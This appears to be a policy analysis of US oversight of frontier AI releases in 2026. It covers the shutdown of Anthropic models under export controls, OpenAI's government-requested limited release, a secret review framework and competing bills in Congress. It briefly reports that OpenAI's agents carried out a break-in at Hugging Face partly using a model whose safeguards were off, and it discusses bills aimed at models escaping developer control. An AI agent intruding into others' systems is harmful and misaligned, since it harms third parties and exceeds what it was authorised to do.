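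Only Anthropic has published its evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the danger justified the response. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. If so, the shutdown did almost nothing to limit what attackers could do. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

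Anthropic says it had also worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before the launch, as a developer would under a voluntary scheme. Sexton notes that the officials who received Amazon's warning had taken no part in those evaluations. The company's cooperation therefore gave it no protection from those officials.

### OpenAI's managed release and the end of the controls

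The administration took a softer approach to OpenAI. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began by giving the model to about 20 partners on June 26.

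OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement a little differently, as a preview for trusted partners whose names the company had shared with the government. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The company went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

On the same day, Lutnick allowed more than 100 approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release for July 9.

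| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General sale | Vetted partners | Unreleased |
| June 12 | Shut off | Shut off | Unreleased |
| June 26 | Shut off | Approved organizations | About 20 partners |
| July 1 | General sale | Approved organizations | About 20 partners |
| July 9 | General sale | Approved organizations | General sale |

The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases are the two best for judging the industry's premise that government reviews cause harmful delay. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began. Both delays were shorter than the 30 days the order allows for government access alone, so their length is weak evidence against a review with a deadline. The manner of the Anthropic shutdown probably did more harm than its length. Customers lost a product they were already using, with no warning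 and no return date, and the security teams the order was supposed to favor lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

### How a voluntary scheme can be hard to refuse

When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements can be legally correct, because Anthropic was subject to a license requirement and OpenAI was not. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so it would have been unwise to treat the government's request as optional.

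Suppose a company thinks that refusing to delay a release carries a one-in-four chance of a 60-day ban. Its expected loss from refusing is 15 days of sales (0.25 × 60), so it is better off accepting any delay shorter than that. Officials can therefore get the delay without imposing the ban or defending it in court. They also don't have to state what would satisfy them, and a company that doesn't know the standard will tend to offer more than a written rule would require.

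In its announcement of June 30, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious failures, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for official research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing, and it may have wanted to do the rest anyway. But it negotiated them while it needed Lutnick's consent to sell its best products, and his letter of June 26 cited a commitment on standards and releases as a sign of progress. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on which further partners should get Mythos 5.

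In the letter of June 26, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the license terms and the list of approved organizations at any time. He has since withdrawn those terms, but the Commerce Department could send another such letter at any time. A company planning a release has to take that into account regardless of the executive order's language on licenses.

Uncertainty also discourages companies from complaining. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), an adviser to several frontier developers told Politico that the companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that lobbying too hard would bring export controls or other retaliation. This fear makes public praise for the process hard to interpret. Altman called OpenAI's experience "very productive" on CNBC, and he may have meant it, but he would have had reason to say so even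 if he didn't.

### The framework that officials finished but did not publish

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that on August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not describe the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials briefed a larger group of companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would see the details. The order classifies the cyber test and its threshold but doesn't require the framework itself to be secret.

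Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several agencies share the review and want to receive models as close to launch as possible. This should prevent a repeat of what happened with Mythos Preview, when AISI first tested an unfinished version. However, testing late leaves little time to fix any problems found.

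During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with limited access for the developer's own employees. That is stricter than anything in OpenAI's blueprint, and it would address the danger from a company's internal use of a model, which tests before release usually miss.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Developers of these models would avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The omission is a serious security weakness because developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

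Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A foreign government could learn from a published threshold what American officials consider dangerous, and detailed test results could help attackers. But officials could publish the deadlines, the grounds for asking a developer to delay, and how a company can challenge a decision without revealing any test questions or creating either risk.

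### What critics and industry concluded

Sexton concludes that review has to be compulsory because a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, which Americans would not accept from makers of cars, medicines or nuclear equipment. He wants an independent judgment before launch on whether each frontier model is safe, and at least $100 million a year for CAISI. He also objects that the government treated Fable 5 far more harshly than GPT-5.5, which he considers similar. That comparison is reasonable when Fable 5's filters are working, but the underlying model was considerably better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

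So far, the large American developers have stayed in the scheme, and events in June suggested that leaving would hurt them. The concern that developers will leave is therefore more convincing under a future administration that has no interest in pressing them, or for a developer with little business in the United States. The complaint that the scheme provides little assurance is already stronger, because the public can't see the standard, the findings or the reasons for a decision. A hospital or a bank can therefore learn very little from a completed review about whether a model is safe.

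GPT-5.6 also shows that even a careful review before release can leave officials with no control over how the developer uses the model. A week after the model's general release, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out partly with GPT-5.6. Some of the model's safeguards were off during the break-in, so the incident doesn't prove that CAISI misjudged the public version.

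One senior industry executive told Politico that the government had created "a de facto European-style licensing regime", and others considered it worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The comparison with Europe is unfair because the EU's AI Act requires no approval before release and, unlike the US scheme, has a published text. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, spoke of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was too pessimistic, since both companies' models were on general sale within two weeks.

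The underlying complaint is still fair. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said companies needed a formal process instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic went further, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who normally argues against new technology rules, similarly told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's approach.

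Critics and companies therefore both want written rules, but Sexton wants them to bind developers, while Lekas wants them to keep officials from improvising. One statute could do both by making testing compulsory and limiting why and for how long officials can hold a model back. It would also have to restrict the use of export controls on models, or the Commerce Department could still bypass the new process.

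### The task force and CAISI's position in late 2026

On October 4, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He announced it after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is to consult groups including consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The task force has 120 days, which run into early 2027, so in December companies were still working under the unpublished August framework.

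The choice of Clayton moves AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies, a shift Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned against in July. These agencies know much about foreign hackers and weapons programs, but they tend toward secrecy and have little experience regulating American companies. Representative Lori Trahan likewise wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

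CAISI, the obvious candidate, has become less transparent. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations, and the AP reported in November that it still had no permanent director. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, and without published evaluations, nobody outside the government could tell if it did.

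## Anthropic's draft bill and its rivals in Congress

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to shut off two of Anthropic's models. That month, Anthropic proposed that Congress create a proper legal power to block dangerous models. By October, the company was circulating a draft bill that would have made such a power very hard to use. Several members of Congress have written stricter bills, but none had become law by December.

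### The options in Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also have to start hiring independent evaluators within six months of the law's passage. An evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether the developer had judged the risks correctly.

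The framework is less definite about what should happen if the answer is no. Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter unsafe models, and offered parts that lawmakers could combine. An agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
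- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards switched on

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It would impose these measures itself in a strict version, while in a lighter one it would have to persuade a court and could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers could "begin with a lighter-touch model" and reconsider as AI models improve and evaluators gain experience.

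The first three grounds partly address the premise that the government lacks the skill to license models, because an official can check whether a report exists without being able to judge a model. The fourth requires expertise, but the evaluator can supply it. The weakness of the lighter version is that government scientists could do nothing about a danger that only they had noticed, perhaps from classified intelligence. The framework still goes further than OpenAI's plan, in which a test can never block a release, but not as far as Microsoft's call for a power to halt any frontier model.

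### The draft bill of October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the bill would work. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

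To block a model's release or use, the department would have to petition a federal court. It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a developer must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft uses them to define which models a court can stop, and requires an "imminent" risk where SB 53 requires only a "material" one.

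According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend a model. If the court petition were the only remaining option, the Commerce Secretary could not repeat the June shutdown.

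The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates objected first to the evaluators. The draft sets no standards for them and requires no license, so they could certify themselves. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Forbidding payment by result doesn't remove this incentive, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's report can hire another next time. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky securities paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies.

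In its June framework, Anthropic had warned of this danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", and suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common fund. The October draft left out these remedies.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed to an imbalance in its instructions to the court. The judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from failing to block it. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case. But only the developer's lawyers, not the department's, could cite the text of the law to support their argument about harm.

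Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim wrote that a dangerous release might be harder to stop under the draft than under existing law. That is plausible, but the existing federal power is a use of export controls that lawyers doubt is legal. People who thought the June shutdown was arbitrary may see a public court case as an improvement.

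The draft is also rigid, because only Congress could tighten its rules. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states would lose much of their power to fill the gap. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June advice to start light and revisit the choice later, and with co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

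Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than its main rival on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he thinks it is clearly the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government, and he quotes Mowshowitz making the same point. The timing fits this explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that in June the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Still, limits on official power may be needed even if Anthropic has selfish reasons for wanting them.

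Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later said the draft had gone too far on state law. Neither concession changes the requirement that a risk be imminent, which would probably decide more cases than any other part of the draft.

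### What "imminent" leaves out

Suppose that a new model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The numbers are invented, but they show how the test works:

- Expected deaths per year: 0.001 × 100,000 = 100
- Chance of an attack on any given day: 0.001 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 in 365,000
- Chance of at least one attack in ten years: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent

The expected toll each year is twice the 50 deaths in the draft, but no attack is imminent. Nobody has chosen a target or bought any equipment, and the most likely outcome is that nothing happens for decades. If the judge gives "imminent" its ordinary meaning, the department loses. If a second model will almost certainly help a known group kill 60 people next month, the department could win that case, although the expected toll is lower and the danger may end when the police arrest the group.

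A one-in-a-thousand risk is plausible. The forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial would raise their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 by about four in a thousand if there were strong evidence that AI helps novices. That increase covers all models together.

The test therefore suits cyberattacks better than biological weapons. Cyberattacks are frequent and often leave traces while under way, so the department might be able to show a court that a large one was coming. By the time a biological attack is imminent, the attacker may no longer need the model. The 72-hour reporting duty has the same gap, since an evaluator who found the first model's risk would not have to warn the department quickly.

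Even if the model is expected to cause 100 deaths a year, the government shouldn't necessarily block it. If each life is valued at $10 million, blocking the model would be worthwhile only if it cost everyone else less than $1 billion a year, and a frontier model could easily be worth more than that to its users. The benefit of blocking it would also shrink once a comparable open-weight model appeared. A judge could weigh all of this under a test of serious risk, but under the draft's test the case would fail before the judge considered any of it.

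### Why courts and companies may want a strict test

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the experts' estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the expected toll in the example could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 deaths a year, and each side would find an expert to support its preferred figure. Judges are used to deciding whether something has happened or is about to happen, and they can examine evidence that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a particular group is preparing an attack. American courts generally require anyone seeking an injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, so they would be familiar with a strict test.

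Multiplying small chances by huge harms can also justify blocking almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a determined official could allege a risk of that size for nearly every frontier model. Companies fear that a government would use such a loose standard against developers it disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this after the unexplained shutdown in June.

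These are good reasons to demand strong evidence, but Congress could ask for evidence of a serious risk instead of an imminent one. American merger law already works this way. The government has to show that a merger may substantially reduce competition, which is a prediction, and judges decide after hearing economists for both sides. Congress could require the Commerce Department to show that a model adds a substantial risk beyond that of models already available, using tests that the developer can challenge. It could also require the department to treat equally capable models alike, as Anthropic's June framework suggested.

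That framework also used imminence better. A significant risk was enough for the agency to seek a remedy, and an imminent one would either let the agency act before the court ruled or put the case on a faster track. Under one option, the emergency measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. It makes sense to require imminence for faster action, because an official who acts before a hearing is more likely to be wrong.

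### The rival bills

The main alternative began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes a system in which CAISI licenses private auditors and can revoke their licenses. The auditors would check whether a large developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This would have been substantially stricter than California's approach, which requires only that a company follow its own plan. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, more than six times its present budget.

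It also addressed the shortage of people to repair the flaws that models find, one of the problems that Project Glasswing exposed. Large developers would have had to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, and the government could have paid for patching. Few other proposals address this shortage.

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a revised version on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would place more duties on larger developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, all frontier developers would publish reports on new models, large ones would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and only the very largest would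 need a licensed outside verifier. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions.

Three stricter proposals had appeared by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again. On December 2, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. The table relies mainly on Trahan's summaries and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the December versions.

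| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act and its revision | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI | July: an under secretary. Revision: a new Commerce Department regulator | A new Commerce Department regulator | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |
| Testing | Licensed private auditors | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
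| Blocking power | Court orders against developers that break the rules | July: fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Revision: power to block dangerous models | No release without approval | Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
| Liability | Ordinary lawsuits continue, but auditors are immune | No special rule reported | No special rule reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
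| Preemption | State laws on developing models, for three years | July: state frontier laws. Revision: stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Status, December 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | July bill in committee; revision has no Republican sponsor | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills with a full licensing system, which makes it the clearest example of what opponents mean by prior approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The description fits GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request, but a statute would make public the grounds for refusing a release.

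The revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator with the power to block models but no standard to apply would have a lot of discretion, which is what companies complained about in June. So a bill with fewer rules could be less predictable for developers than one with detailed standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover the period in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. The liability rule is less useful against misuse than it sounds, because it concerns unintended model behavior. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the victims might still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

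The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Open-weight models currently trail the best hosted ones in hacking by about five months, so the models that prompted the law would probably have downloadable equivalents well before the first compulsory test. Jacobs says the emergency power applies to a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This standard resembles the one in Anthropic's draft and would exclude the one-in-a-thousand model for the same reason. In the SAFE AI Act, however, the ordinary power to refuse a release would eventually cover such cases.

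Other members have proposed narrower or more drastic measures. In July, Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing another "kill switch" bill, Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these three proposals had a vote scheduled, Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

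### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Companies and many Republicans wanted Congress to override state AI laws, while many Democrats wanted binding rules for frontier developers. Neither side could easily pass its half alone, so most of the bargaining in 2026 was over combining the two. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities was a motive, so evidence about a danger did help to produce this compromise.

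The sponsors argue that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules and give developers "clear rules of the road", as Obernolte put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). There is also a safety argument for the trade, because a federal agency can use classified intelligence and hire specialists that a state office can't afford, and federal rules would bind developers even if their home state repealed its own law.

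The main objection is that Congress might replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Consumer, child-safety and AI safety groups raised it in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked for mandatory standards set by the government instead of by companies, and for a federal "floor" that states could build on. Opponents of the June draft had called it "a giveaway to the AI industry" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That charge seems too strong, because the draft includes licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million a day, both stricter than anything in California's law.

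A better objection, which Khan raised to OpenAI's plan, is that preemption could begin before the federal tests were ready. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on developing models. If the federal system had needed 18 months to start working, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, half of the three years would have passed with neither set of rules fully in operation. But the three-year limit would make Congress look at the results and give companies a reason to cooperate, because failure would bring the state laws back.

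State attorneys general could still have pursued penalties under the June draft, but the Washington Examiner reports that the federal government could have frozen and overridden a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration friendly to a company could have used that power to take over a case and then do little with it.

Anthropic's June position was close to the critics'. The company wrote that Congress should override state law only after passing a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only for the functions that the federal law took over. Under this approach, developers that complied with federal rules could still be sued under state law. The October draft, which combined broad limits on state action with a weak federal power, did not meet the company's own conditions.

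As of December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The summer's incidents and the midterm elections probably contributed. But without preemption, industry and its Republican allies gain much less from the bills. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer, presents the lack of preemption as an advantage because it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards.

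In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have been negotiating a separate bill. Sources told Semafor that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz, who warned in 2025 against "heavy handed" prior approval, said the bill covered catastrophic biological or nuclear threats and did not mention cyberattacks. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Democrats will control the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed, and will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
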